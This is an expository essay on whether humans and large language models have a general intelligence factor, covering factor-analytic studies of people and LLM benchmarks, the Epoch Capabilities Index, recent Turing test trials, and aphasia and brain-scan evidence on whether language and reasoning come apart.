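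Suppose vocabulary and reading help each other grow, so that a person's final level in each is the limit they would reach in it alone plus a quarter of their final level in the other. Ann and Ben both have a vocabulary limit of 100, but Ann's limit for reading is 80 and Ben's is 110. Ann ends up with a vocabulary of 128 and a reading level of 112, while Ben reaches 136 and 144. Ben's vocabulary is larger only because his limit for reading was higher. Across a population whose limits are uncorrelated and equally variable, final vocabulary and final reading would correlate at 0.47. The model includes no general ability, so this correlation comes entirely from the two abilities helping each other grow.

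Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but the overlap between tests isn't random. They think each test uses processes specific to its subject, such as words or shapes, along with executive processes, which control attention and keep a goal and the relevant information in mind. Someone rotating a shape has to remember what it looked like before, and someone working through a long sentence has to remember how it began. Tests use these executive processes more often than any specific ones, so people with strong executive processes tend to do well on many tests.

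Process overlap theory explains why *g* correlates very strongly with fluid ability in particular, since solving new problems depends heavily on executive processes. Thomson's random sampling gives no reason to expect this. But there are several executive processes, and different tests use different ones, so they don't amount to a single general ability.

The four explanations differ most clearly over what should happen if practice improves one ability.

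| Explanation | Why scores correlate | Expected effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | All tests depend on it | None, unless practice raises the general ability itself |
| Sampling | Tests use some of the same elements | Immediate gains wherever a test uses the improved elements |
| Mutualism | Abilities help each other grow | Gradual gains in the abilities that benefit |
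| Process overlap | Tests use some of the same executive processes | Broad gains only if practice improves an executive process |

These predictions are hard to test cleanly. Reading lessons also teach words directly, so a child's vocabulary could improve for reasons unrelated to mutualism. More than one explanation can also be true: executive processes might explain part of the positive manifold among adults, and mutualism in childhood might explain another part.

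### Evidence besides the correlations

Brain damage can impair verbal abilities while leaving spatial ones intact, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway consider this strong evidence against a single ability, because if a person used the same ability for vocabulary and mental rotation, an injury couldn't damage performance on only one of them. But each test could require both a general ability and a specific one, and an injury could destroy only the specific one. Kovacs and Conway concede that defenders of *g* can make this reply, but find it less convincing for brain damage than for other evidence, because they see no place in the brain where general intelligence could be. Their objection is effective against a general process with its own location, but less so against Jensen's version, since speed or efficiency could be a property of the whole brain.

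Scores have also risen over the generations, some much more than others, in what is called the Flynn effect. Kovacs and Conway report gains as high as 15 IQ points per generation on tests of fluid reasoning such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete visual patterns. Vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores rose only 2 or 3 points in half a century. If a single ability had improved, we would expect all these scores to rise substantially. Some defenders of *g* answer that the Flynn effect has nothing to do with *g*, though this is controversial. Either way, abilities that correlate within one generation can change separately between generations.

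### Two networks in the brain

In *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), Hampshire, Highfield, Parkin and Owen used brain scans to try to distinguish between the explanations. More than 44,000 people took 12 short tests online. Some tests mainly involved memory, such as repeating a string of digits or remembering which locations had lit up. Others required reasoning, such as rotating shapes, planning moves and making deductions. A separate group of 16 people took the same tests in an MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity.

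The researchers focused on brain regions that become active during many kinds of demanding task, and found two networks there, one most active in memory tasks and the other in reasoning tasks. The online scores yielded three factors, for short-term memory, reasoning and verbal ability. The loadings on the memory and reasoning factors resembled the pattern of activity in the two networks.

Hampshire and his colleagues then simulated a population in which the capacities of the networks were uncorrelated. Each simulated person's score on a task was a mixture of these capacities, in proportions taken from the scans, plus random noise. The simulated scores still had a general factor, because nearly every task used more than one network. The researchers concluded that *g* mostly reflects this mixing and is not a valid measure of a single general intelligence. Their explanation is similar to Thomson's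 and to process overlap, but it involves a few networks instead of a thousand elements. Their university went further, announcing in a press release that the study "debunks the IQ myth".

Haier and colleagues objected that the analysis had assumed its main result. Factor analysis can describe the same correlations in several ways, and researchers move between them by *rotating* the factors. For example, suppose there are two memory tests and two reasoning tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.73, and tests of different kinds at 0.48. All three of these descriptions reproduce those correlations, apart from rounding:

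| Description | Loadings of memory tests | Loadings of reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent abilities, mixed in every test | 0.8 on memory, 0.3 on reasoning | 0.3 on memory, 0.8 on reasoning |
| A general ability, plus an independent factor that favours memory over reasoning | 0.78 and 0.35 | 0.78 and −0.35 |
| Two abilities that correlate at 0.66, with only one in each test | 0.85 on memory | 0.85 on reasoning |

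Hampshire's team used a rotation that forces the factors to be independent. Haier and colleagues point out that before the rotation, the brain data had a general factor as strong as those usually found in test scores. Hampshire's team checked the result with a second method, but that method also required independence, so its agreement with the first added little evidence that the factors are independent.

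Haier and colleagues' other main objection was that Hampshire's team averaged brain activity over all 16 people scanned, which removed the differences between individuals, and then used those averages to explain why thousands of other individuals differed. They also complained that the published paper didn't give the participants' ages or range of ability, that the team had excluded more than half of the online participants, and that the simulation only recovered a structure the team had put into it.

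In their published reply, *RE*, Hampshire and Owen (2014) argue that the scans provide a reason to prefer one rotation. They compared brain activity during each task with activity at rest, a comparison that involves no rotation. Across the 12 tasks, activity in one region on the right side of the brain correlated at 0.91 with activity in its counterpart on the left, but at only 0.06 and −0.18 with activity in two regions of the other network. They also found that the unrotated general factor in the scans did not correlate significantly with the one in the test scores (0.17), whereas the rotated factors matched well.

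The evidence for separate networks is convincing, but their capacities could still be correlated across people, as arm and leg lengths are. The weak match between the two general factors is also less informative than it looks, because it is a correlation across only 12 tasks, and with so few, any correlation below about 0.58 is not statistically significant.

Hampshire and Owen accept that distinct networks could have highly correlated capacities, and they ran new simulations to estimate the correlation. The simulated scores best matched the real ones when the correlation was close to zero. When it was set above 0.35, the simulated scores had only one significant factor, although the real scores had three. This is a better answer to the charge of circularity, because the best match could have been at a higher correlation. But Hampshire and Owen assume that a network's activity during a task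 shows how much people's scores depend on its capacity, and a network could be very active in everyone without explaining why some people do better. They call the result an approximation, and note that an additional general network would have the same effect in the simulation as correlated capacities.

Ashton, Lee and Visser (2014) also commented on the study, in *Higher-order g versus blended variable models of mental ability*. The two models in the title have different consequences for purer tests. If every score is a blend of independent abilities, a memory test that required no reasoning should be uncorrelated with a reasoning test that required no memory, whereas the two should still correlate if a general ability underlies both. But it is hard to design a reasoning test that people can do without remembering the question, so a supporter of blending can attribute any remaining correlation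 to an impure test.

A blog post in Discover points out that *g* would still be useful for some purposes even if tests blend separate abilities. If every task requires both memory and reasoning, the sum of a person's memory and reasoning is in effect a *g* score, since it affects how well they do on every task. The post compares this to aptitude for basketball, which we could measure even though it depends on both height and agility.

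## Whether AI systems have a general ability

Spearman compared pupils' results in different subjects, and researchers have since done the same for LLMs, treating each model as a pupil and each benchmark as a subject. LLMs that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so they have a positive manifold too, and it is often stronger than the human one. But LLMs differ from one another in ways that people don't. The largest may have a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and that alone might make it better at everything.

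### The factor analyses

Ryan Burnell and colleagues did the first factor analysis of LLMs in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They used results for 29 LLMs on 34 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks (the task count is from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, which resembles the human hierarchy of abilities. But 29 models is a small sample for factor analysis, and the three factors fitted the data badly by the usual standards of social science.

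David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591 models with scores on 12 benchmarks. They expected to find the broad abilities of the CHC theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a narrower one for reading, writing and subject knowledge. They preferred to call the models' ability "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled crystallized ability and they saw little sign of fluid ability.

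*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) fitted a one-factor model to two versions of the same leaderboard. The older version had 3,792 models and six benchmarks. The benchmarks' loadings on the factor ranged from 0.65 for TruthfulQA, whose questions many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, to 0.997 for a set of school science questions. The factor accounts for 77% of the variance, calculated by averaging the squared loadings. In the newer version, which had 1,543 models and six different benchmarks, the factor accounts for 54%.

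One factor wasn't sufficient, even though the loadings were high. On the older leaderboard, the one-factor model's RMSEA (a standard measure of misfit) was 0.304, and Federiakin accepts only values below 0.08. Some benchmarks had more in common than the factor could explain. For example, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) still correlated at 0.40 after he allowed for the factor, probably because some of MMLU's questions are mathematical. But these leftover correlations are less reliable than the factor itself. On the newer leaderboard, he needed to include four of them in the model when he corrected the scores for guessing and five when he didn't, and only two pairs of benchmarks appeared both times.

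In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 LLMs on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor. They regard this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure, with the first principal component accounting for 90% of the variance in scores on its five main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (writing code) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but companies report different benchmarks for different models, so more than half of the table was empty. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks.

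Krakauer found only positive correlations in both a set of six benchmarks and a set of eight. He writes at one point that the six benchmarks give 28 correlations, when they give 15 and the eight give 28, but this slip doesn't affect his conclusion. However, the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was just 0.04. He also accepted correlations based on as few as five models, and with five models any correlation below about 0.88 could easily be due to chance.

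| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM tasks | Exploratory factor analysis | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor, 66% |
| Federiakin, older leaderboard | 3,792 | 6 | One-factor model | 77%, poor fit |
| Federiakin, newer leaderboard | 1,543 | 6 | One-factor model | 54%, better fit |
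| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component, 90% |

A component's share is higher than a factor's, but only slightly with these five benchmarks, where 90% for a component corresponds to about 88% for a factor. All the percentages in the table are above the 40% and 50% that Kovacs and Conway cite for *g*. However, the human figures come from large and varied sets of tests, while two of Krakauer's five benchmarks are maths tests. Giving people two maths tests, a science test, a coding test and a general-knowledge quiz would probably also produce a larger general factor than usual.

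These studies also include only LLMs, which are one family of AI systems. Adding calculators and chess computers to the sample would weaken the correlations.

### Why size and date matter

Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so their scores on different tests could correlate even without a general ability. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary would correlate with arithmetic and shoe size because all three increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age. For LLMs, the closest thing to age is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model.

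Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.90, and each correlates at 0.93 with training compute (measured on a suitable scale, such as its logarithm). If the benchmarks had nothing in common except compute, their correlation would be 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865. The actual correlation is higher by only 0.035. To find the correlation among models with the same compute, we divide this by the share of each benchmark's variance that compute doesn't explain:

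(0.90 − 0.93²) / (1 − 0.93²) = 0.0351 / 0.1351 ≈ 0.26.

Two benchmarks that seemed to share 81% of their variance share only about 7% once compute is held fixed. This result is very sensitive to how strongly each benchmark correlates with compute. If each correlated with compute at 0.90, the remaining correlation between the benchmarks would be 0.47, and at 0.95 it would be slightly below zero. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, so researchers can't calculate this precisely for many models.

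The original correlation is still real. A fifteen-year-old knows more words and more arithmetic than a five-year-old, and a model with more compute may be better at both maths and coding. Anyone predicting how a model will do on a new task can use the full correlation of 0.90, whatever its cause.

The correlation is much weaker evidence about what happens inside the model. Extra compute might improve one general ability that the model uses for every task, or it might improve hundreds of separate abilities at once. Either would produce a positive manifold, just as either a general ability or Thomson's independent elements could produce the same correlations in people. The correlation therefore supports the unity view less than its size suggests, if that view means that there is a single underlying ability. It does support the weaker claim that "more capable" is a useful description of LLMs.

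### Results after allowing for size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tries to separate ability from size in 4,395 LLMs from the newer Hugging Face leaderboard. The study used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which LLMs once did worse than the average human. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as they change places.

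The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The study then fitted a curve for each task to predict a model's score from its number of parameters, which explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. The parts of the scores that size didn't explain still correlated at 0.48 on average, although a few pairs of tasks had slightly negative correlations. With 19 tasks, an average correlation of 0.48 means that the first principal component accounts for at least 51% of the variance, compared with at least 66% before the adjustment. A large general factor therefore remains among models of similar size.

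The study itself, however, argues that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for a system's size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and it was closely related to size. In the study's preferred model, which takes size into account, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, so no single one dominated.

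But unlike the ordinary model, the preferred one both includes size and stretches the scale of scores near the top and bottom, where large gains in ability may produce only small gains in marks. When the study stretched the scale without including size, the three factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale alone broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. Finding several large factors also doesn't rule out a general factor above them, because those factors could correlate with one another, as Thurstone's primary abilities did.

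Another of the study's tests suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. It set aside one task at a time and predicted how the best fifth of models would do on it. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for predictions from principal components of the other 18 tasks and 1.16 for predictions from the study's own factors. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but both were far better than size alone. Some of their advantage may come from narrower abilities that a few tasks share, so the result doesn't prove that there is a general ability.

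Controlling for the number of parameters also does not fully control for compute, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. The sample is less informative than its size suggests. The leaderboard's models have only 64 distinct architectures, and Ilić and Gignac discarded most of the older leaderboard's entries as redundant.

### The rise and fall of G

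Krakauer controls for release date instead of size. He subtracts the score predicted by each benchmark's trend over time from a model's actual score. Release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in his five main benchmarks. After the subtraction, all ten correlations between the benchmarks are still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component explains 77% of the variance, down from 90%. Steady improvement over time therefore accounts for only part of the general factor. But companies often release larger and smaller models together, so subtracting the trend still leaves differences in compute.

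LLMs' scores on the general factor rose over time. The "fall" in the title of his paper is a drop in the share of variance that the first component accounts for when he divides the models by period.

| Release period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
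| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

Krakauer thinks the share rose while companies were building larger versions of much the same design, then fell as they specialised. Some, for instance, trained models especially for coding, and others built models that work through a problem at length before answering. This is plausible, since abilities become less correlated when different companies improve different ones.

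The evidence that the general factor weakened is thin. In the last period, the first component accounts for 64% of the variance, but that figure comes from four models. If four people took four unrelated tests, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average, because there are so few people. The 64% therefore can't show whether the general factor had weakened or disappeared. Krakauer treats the last period as descriptive and relies more on the earlier drop from 92% to 77%.

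That drop is the difference between two groups of seven models, and it corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from about 0.90 to 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks, a difference of that size between groups of seven could easily arise by chance. Averaging ten pairs reduces the effect of chance, but by much less than it would if each pair came from different models.

Krakauer argues that improvement over time can't explain the drop, because the models in each period came out within a few months of one another. But the period with the 92% figure lasted 13 months, and he estimates that scores on MATH rose by 34 percentage points a year. That period also included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of his 19 models. A wide range of ability tends to raise correlations, just as testing five-year-olds alongside fifteen-year-olds would. Later models were also closer to full marks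 on some benchmarks, which leaves less room for their scores to differ.

He also believes that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities, because after he removes the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks are negative and the average of all ten is −0.24. But removing it would produce negative correlations even without trade-offs. When all five benchmarks have equal weight in the first component, what remains of each model's five scores must add up to zero, so a model that scores higher than the component predicts on one benchmark must score lower than it predicts on another. If these remainders also vary by the same amount on every benchmark, their average correlation is exactly −0.25.

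The pattern of the correlations, more than their average, suggests two narrower abilities below the general one, perhaps one for difficult reasoning and one for carrying out routine steps. What remains of the MATH scores correlates at 0.59 with what remains of GPQA, and GSM8K correlates at 0.53 with HumanEval, while GSM8K and GPQA correlate at −0.80. There is no strong trade-off between the two abilities. When Krakauer removes only the trend over time, GSM8K and GPQA correlate at 0.47, so a model that is good at grade-school maths for its date also tends to be good at graduate science.

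His "Great Rotation", a change in what the general factor measures, is also small. Adding the model DeepSeek V3 to the sample rotates the weights of the five benchmarks by 6.4 degrees. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights is 0.994, where 1 would mean no change.

### One score from many benchmarks

Companies report different benchmarks, so a plain average would compare one model's results on easy tests with another's on hard ones. The research organisation Epoch AI tries to solve this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. It adapts item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a person's ability from questions of different difficulty. Federiakin points out that such methods, unlike a plain average, weight success on harder questions more heavily.

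In its simplest form, the method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. Then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In an invented example, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. One model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73%, while another takes only the hard one and scores 27%. Both have a capability of about 140, 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 below the hard one's, although the first score is nearly three times the second. This comparison works only if enough other models have taken both benchmarks to show how much harder the second one is.

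The units are set by convention, like degrees Fahrenheit, so a model that scores 150 is more capable than one that scores 75, but not twice as capable.

An index of this kind assumes that one dimension is enough, so it can't be evidence that LLMs have a general ability. If half the models were good only at maths and the other half only at coding, the formula would still give each a single number. To test the assumption, researchers have to check whether the differences between actual and expected scores form a pattern. In Krakauer's data, which came partly from Epoch's collection of benchmark results, the second component separates MATH and GPQA from GSM8K and HumanEval, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variance. One number would therefore describe those 19 models quite well. It would be less useful for choosing a model only for coding, because HumanEval correlated only weakly with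 MMLU-Pro.

### Comparing human and machine factors

LLMs could have a general factor quite different from the human one. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims that the two have nothing in common. He attributes the general factor in LLMs to correlations in their training data, limits of their architecture, sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and side effects of dividing text into tokens. He presents this as a theorem but gives no proof and reports no factor analysis. Some of these causes may also have human counterparts. People who spend longer in education learn more about many subjects at once, which is much like correlations in training data.

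Reddy gave LLMs questions based on four of the broad abilities in the CHC theory. He scored the answers by whether they exactly matched the expected answer and, separately, by another LLM's judgment. On the general knowledge questions, all eight models in his results scored 100% for exact matches but between 25% and 62% when the other LLM judged them. He calculates the probability of eight perfect scores on a 50-question test as (1/2⁵⁰)⁸, or about 10⁻¹²⁰, and takes this to refute the whole attempt to measure machines by human standards.

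The calculation treats all 400 answers as coin tosses, but a model that knows the capital of France has a better than 50% chance of naming it correctly. If each answer had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the probability of 400 correct answers would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%.

The perfect scores are also suspicious because LLMs often answer in full sentences, so they should rarely score 100% on exact match. By Reddy's own account, a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" when the expected answer is "Paris" should get no marks. A scoring fault seems the most likely explanation, and it wouldn't be evidence about whether human and machine factors are alike. A test on which every model gets full marks also can't contribute to a general factor.

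A better comparison would be to give the same varied tests to many people and many LLMs, and check whether the tests with high loadings in one group also have high loadings in the other. In people, *g* correlates very strongly with fluid ability. Haznitrama and colleagues found that LLMs' scores on visual puzzles like Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid ability, correlated at only 0.09 with their average on ordinary benchmarks. This could reflect a real difference between the human and LLM general factors, but the study included only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Several models also had trouble reading images, so they may have failed puzzles whose rules they could have worked out.

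Researchers can also compare what is difficult for people and for LLMs. In one test that Haznitrama and colleagues used, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. People struggled to remember where they had looked, and did almost perfectly when they had a record of their earlier moves. The LLMs always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with images.

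The study then compared which versions of the tests were harder for each person and each model. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro correlated with people at 0.72 and 0.79, but for the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative. These figures are rough because the study had only 11 people, and a model could find the same versions hard as people do without having a similar general factor. Reddy's argument relies on treating all LLMs as equally unlike us, and these results are evidence against that.

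Training experiments could reveal more about what causes a general factor than any comparison of test scores. Developers could train two copies of an LLM that differed only in how much arithmetic they practised, and see which other abilities improved. Psychologists can't copy people, but they can give some people extra practice and compare them with others. If arithmetic practice improved an LLM's reading and coding but not people's, the general factors in LLMs and people would probably have different causes, even if the same tests had the highest loadings on both.

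## Whether language and reasoning come apart

Correlations across people or models can't show whether two abilities depend on the same mechanism. Many people have thought language and reasoning so closely connected that they took speech as the sign of reason. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a person from a machine built to look like one, and the first was conversation.

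### Speech as the sign of reason

Descartes thought a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a certain place, but could never arrange words in enough ways to give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He also thought a machine might do some things better than any of us but would fail at others, which would reveal that it worked by the arrangement of its parts and not by knowledge. He called reason a universal instrument that serves in every situation, whereas a mechanical part needs a special arrangement for each action. A clock measures time more accurately than we can, but he didn't think this gave it a mind, and he would presumably have said the same of a calculator.

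He expected every machine to fail both tests, because he thought a single capacity, reason, enables people to pass both. On the bundle view, a machine might pass one and fail the other. But the tests overlap, because a conversation can turn to any subject. A machine that always answered sensibly would need considerable knowledge of chess, cooking and medicine, even if it could only talk.

Alan Turing relied on this breadth in 1950, when he proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. In Turing's sample conversation, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets it wrong, whereas an immediate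 correct answer would have revealed a machine.

The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025) defends the idea behind Turing's imitation game by connecting it with Turing's earlier work on computers. Turing had shown that a single machine, given the right instructions, can compute whatever any other machine computes. If intelligence depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of, then a successful imitation of intelligence is intelligence. But Turing's universal machine matches the other machine on every input, while an interrogator sees only a few replies. Someone could accept Agüera y Arcas's argument and still doubt that five minutes of conversation is enough to tell whether the imitation is successful.

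### Recent trials of the Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report three trials of the test with LLMs, two of which they first released in 2025. In those two, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human and an LLM side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Half of these 1,023 games had eight messages or fewer. In the third trial, another 205 people recruited online played for 15 minutes.

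Some of the LLMs had minimal instructions, which told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

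| Machine and instructions | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute trials, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of games and ELIZA in 23%. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance against it. That standard is demanding but hard to confirm. LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates did not differ significantly from 50%, but with 108 games the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. The result for GPT-4.5 is firmer, because interrogators chose it more often than real people in both groups. Turing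 had predicted only that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. A machine could meet that standard by winning 30% of its games, and ELIZA nearly did so online.

The same results are evidence that the test measures something other than reasoning. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it, although the persona didn't improve its mathematics or logic. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which can't solve simple problems. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the witness's writing style. Some judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human.

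Jones and Bergen deny that the LLMs won by superficial tricks alone, since a machine must seem more human than the person it competes with. That is true, but a witness can seem more human without being more intelligent, and the human witnesses weren't told to play a part. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a witness seems, and that seeming humanlike depended more on intelligence in 1950, when machines were bad at sums and chess. Bergen adds in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear humanlike but were less able to work out for themselves how to do so. Working this out is part of communicating well, because it depends on knowing what the other person expects.

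Whether a machine passes therefore doesn't establish how well it reasons. An LLM that solved hard equations during a chat would probably fail. Descartes' first test was stricter than the one most of these interrogators applied, because it required a sensible answer to anything at all.

### The logic of dissociation

Researchers test whether language and reasoning share a mechanism by looking for people who have lost one and kept the other. A single such case is weak evidence, because both abilities could draw on the same mental resource but need different amounts of it. Suppose following a sentence takes 60 units of that resource and doing a sum takes 30. An injury that leaves a patient with 40 units will destroy the first ability and spare the second.

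A second patient who could follow the sentence but failed at the sum would rule out this explanation, because she would have to have at least 60 units and fewer than 30 at the same time. Neuropsychologists call a pair of cases with opposite patterns a double dissociation.

Both patients have to do the same tasks, however. Suppose a logic puzzle takes 90 units. A patient with 40 units could do sums but not follow sentences, and a patient with 70 could follow sentences but not solve puzzles. Anyone who classed both sums and puzzles as "reasoning" would see a double dissociation, even though the patients had only lost different amounts of one resource. Chance can also produce opposite patterns. If researchers give thousands of patients imperfect tests, a few will do unusually badly on one task and unusually well on another, so researchers need to retest those few.

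Even a genuine double dissociation doesn't prove that two abilities have nothing in common, since a car's headlights and radio can fail separately but run on the same battery. Brain injuries in adults also reveal little about how an ability developed. Someone who can still reason after losing language may have needed language to learn to reason.

### Patients who lose language

Varley and colleagues studied three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain, including S.A., the man who could do arithmetic but could not follow simple spoken sentences. All three could only guess whether written sentences were grammatical, but they could still calculate, even when the problems had brackets. Working out 3 × (4 + 5) requires finishing the inner part before the outer one, much as a listener has to fit one clause inside another. If arithmetic relied on the brain's system for grammar, as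 some researchers had proposed, these men should have failed at problems with brackets.

The cases show only grammar being lost while arithmetic survives, but a single resource explains them poorly, because most people learn to understand "The man killed the lion" years before they can do sums with brackets. The men had lost what is normally the easier ability. The evidence has other limits. All three men were university graduates and one had been a professor of mathematics, so they may have had more practice with numbers than most patients. They also understood single words relatively well, so the study is better evidence about grammar than about vocabulary. And they had learned arithmetic before their injuries. The Psychologist points out that learning mathematics might still depend on language, and Bower, in *Math minus Grammar*, doubts that the study will end the debate over whether children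 use language to develop a sense of number.

Other patients lose both abilities. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a comparison of 14 people who had a form of progressive aphasia, a disease that gradually destroys language, with 28 healthy people. The patients could still recognise digits fairly well and say which of two numbers was larger, but had trouble with all four operations in mental arithmetic. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's language test scores. The patients' trouble with numbers therefore doesn't seem to result only from their trouble with language, though it is hard to be sure from 14 patients and one set of tests.

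*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) collects evidence on many more kinds of thinking. It cites people with severe aphasia who can plan, solve problems in formal logic, reason about causes and find their way around. Some can also work out what another person believes. The paper concludes that language isn't necessary for any form of thought tested so far.

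Evidence for the opposite pattern, impaired reasoning with largely preserved language, includes people with Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, who have intellectual disabilities but can process word meanings and sentence structure much as other people do. Schizophrenia can also impair reasoning but spare language, and some brain injuries make it hard to solve problems without affecting speech. This evidence is less convincing by itself, since understanding ordinary sentences may be easier than the reasoning tests. The evidence for the two patterns also comes from different studies with different tasks. But some people with aphasia succeed at logic and scientific reasoning, which are difficult tasks, so a single resource is unlikely to explain both patterns.

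Fedorenko and her colleagues expect some patients to lose both language and reasoning, because the brain areas involved are close together. This explanation is reasonable for any one patient. But if researchers always explain joint losses this way, such losses can never count as evidence for a shared mechanism, while separate losses always count against one.

### Brain scans and the purpose of language

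Scans of healthy people avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on where an injury fell. Researchers first find a person's language areas, the regions that are more active when the person reads or hears sentences than when they read or hear something similar with no meaning, such as a list of made-up words. They then check whether the same regions become active in other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these regions respond to speech, writing and sign language, but barely respond while people do mathematics, solve logic problems, hold information in memory or read computer code.

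Two other networks are active instead. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult problems and includes regions like those Hampshire's team studied in their work on general intelligence. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what others believe or want, and is separate from the language areas and the multiple demand network.

The separation between language and theory of mind bears on whether communication is a single component of intelligence. In Willimon's scene, the man who made his partner a hot drink said nothing, but he knew what she would understand by it. If the scans are right, he relied more on his theory of mind network than on his language areas, and someone with aphasia might still be able to do the same. Communication would then draw on at least two networks, only one of which is for language.

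Scans can't show that a person could do a task without the language areas, because a region might make a small but necessary contribution that the scanner misses. Patients with damage to those areas are better evidence. Researchers also disagree about the language network itself. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) calls this account of the brain somewhat controversial, citing Murphy and Woolnough's criticism that it relies too heavily on one kind of scan, and Forkel and Hagoort's doubts about separating the form of language from its use.

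Fedorenko and her colleagues also claim that language is mainly for communication. Their evidence is that languages make messages easy to produce and understand. For example, speakers find a sentence harder when directly related words are far apart. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between these words add up to 13 in English order and 15 in Japanese order. Two other orders, which mix the rules of the two languages, give totals of 20 and 22, and few languages use them.

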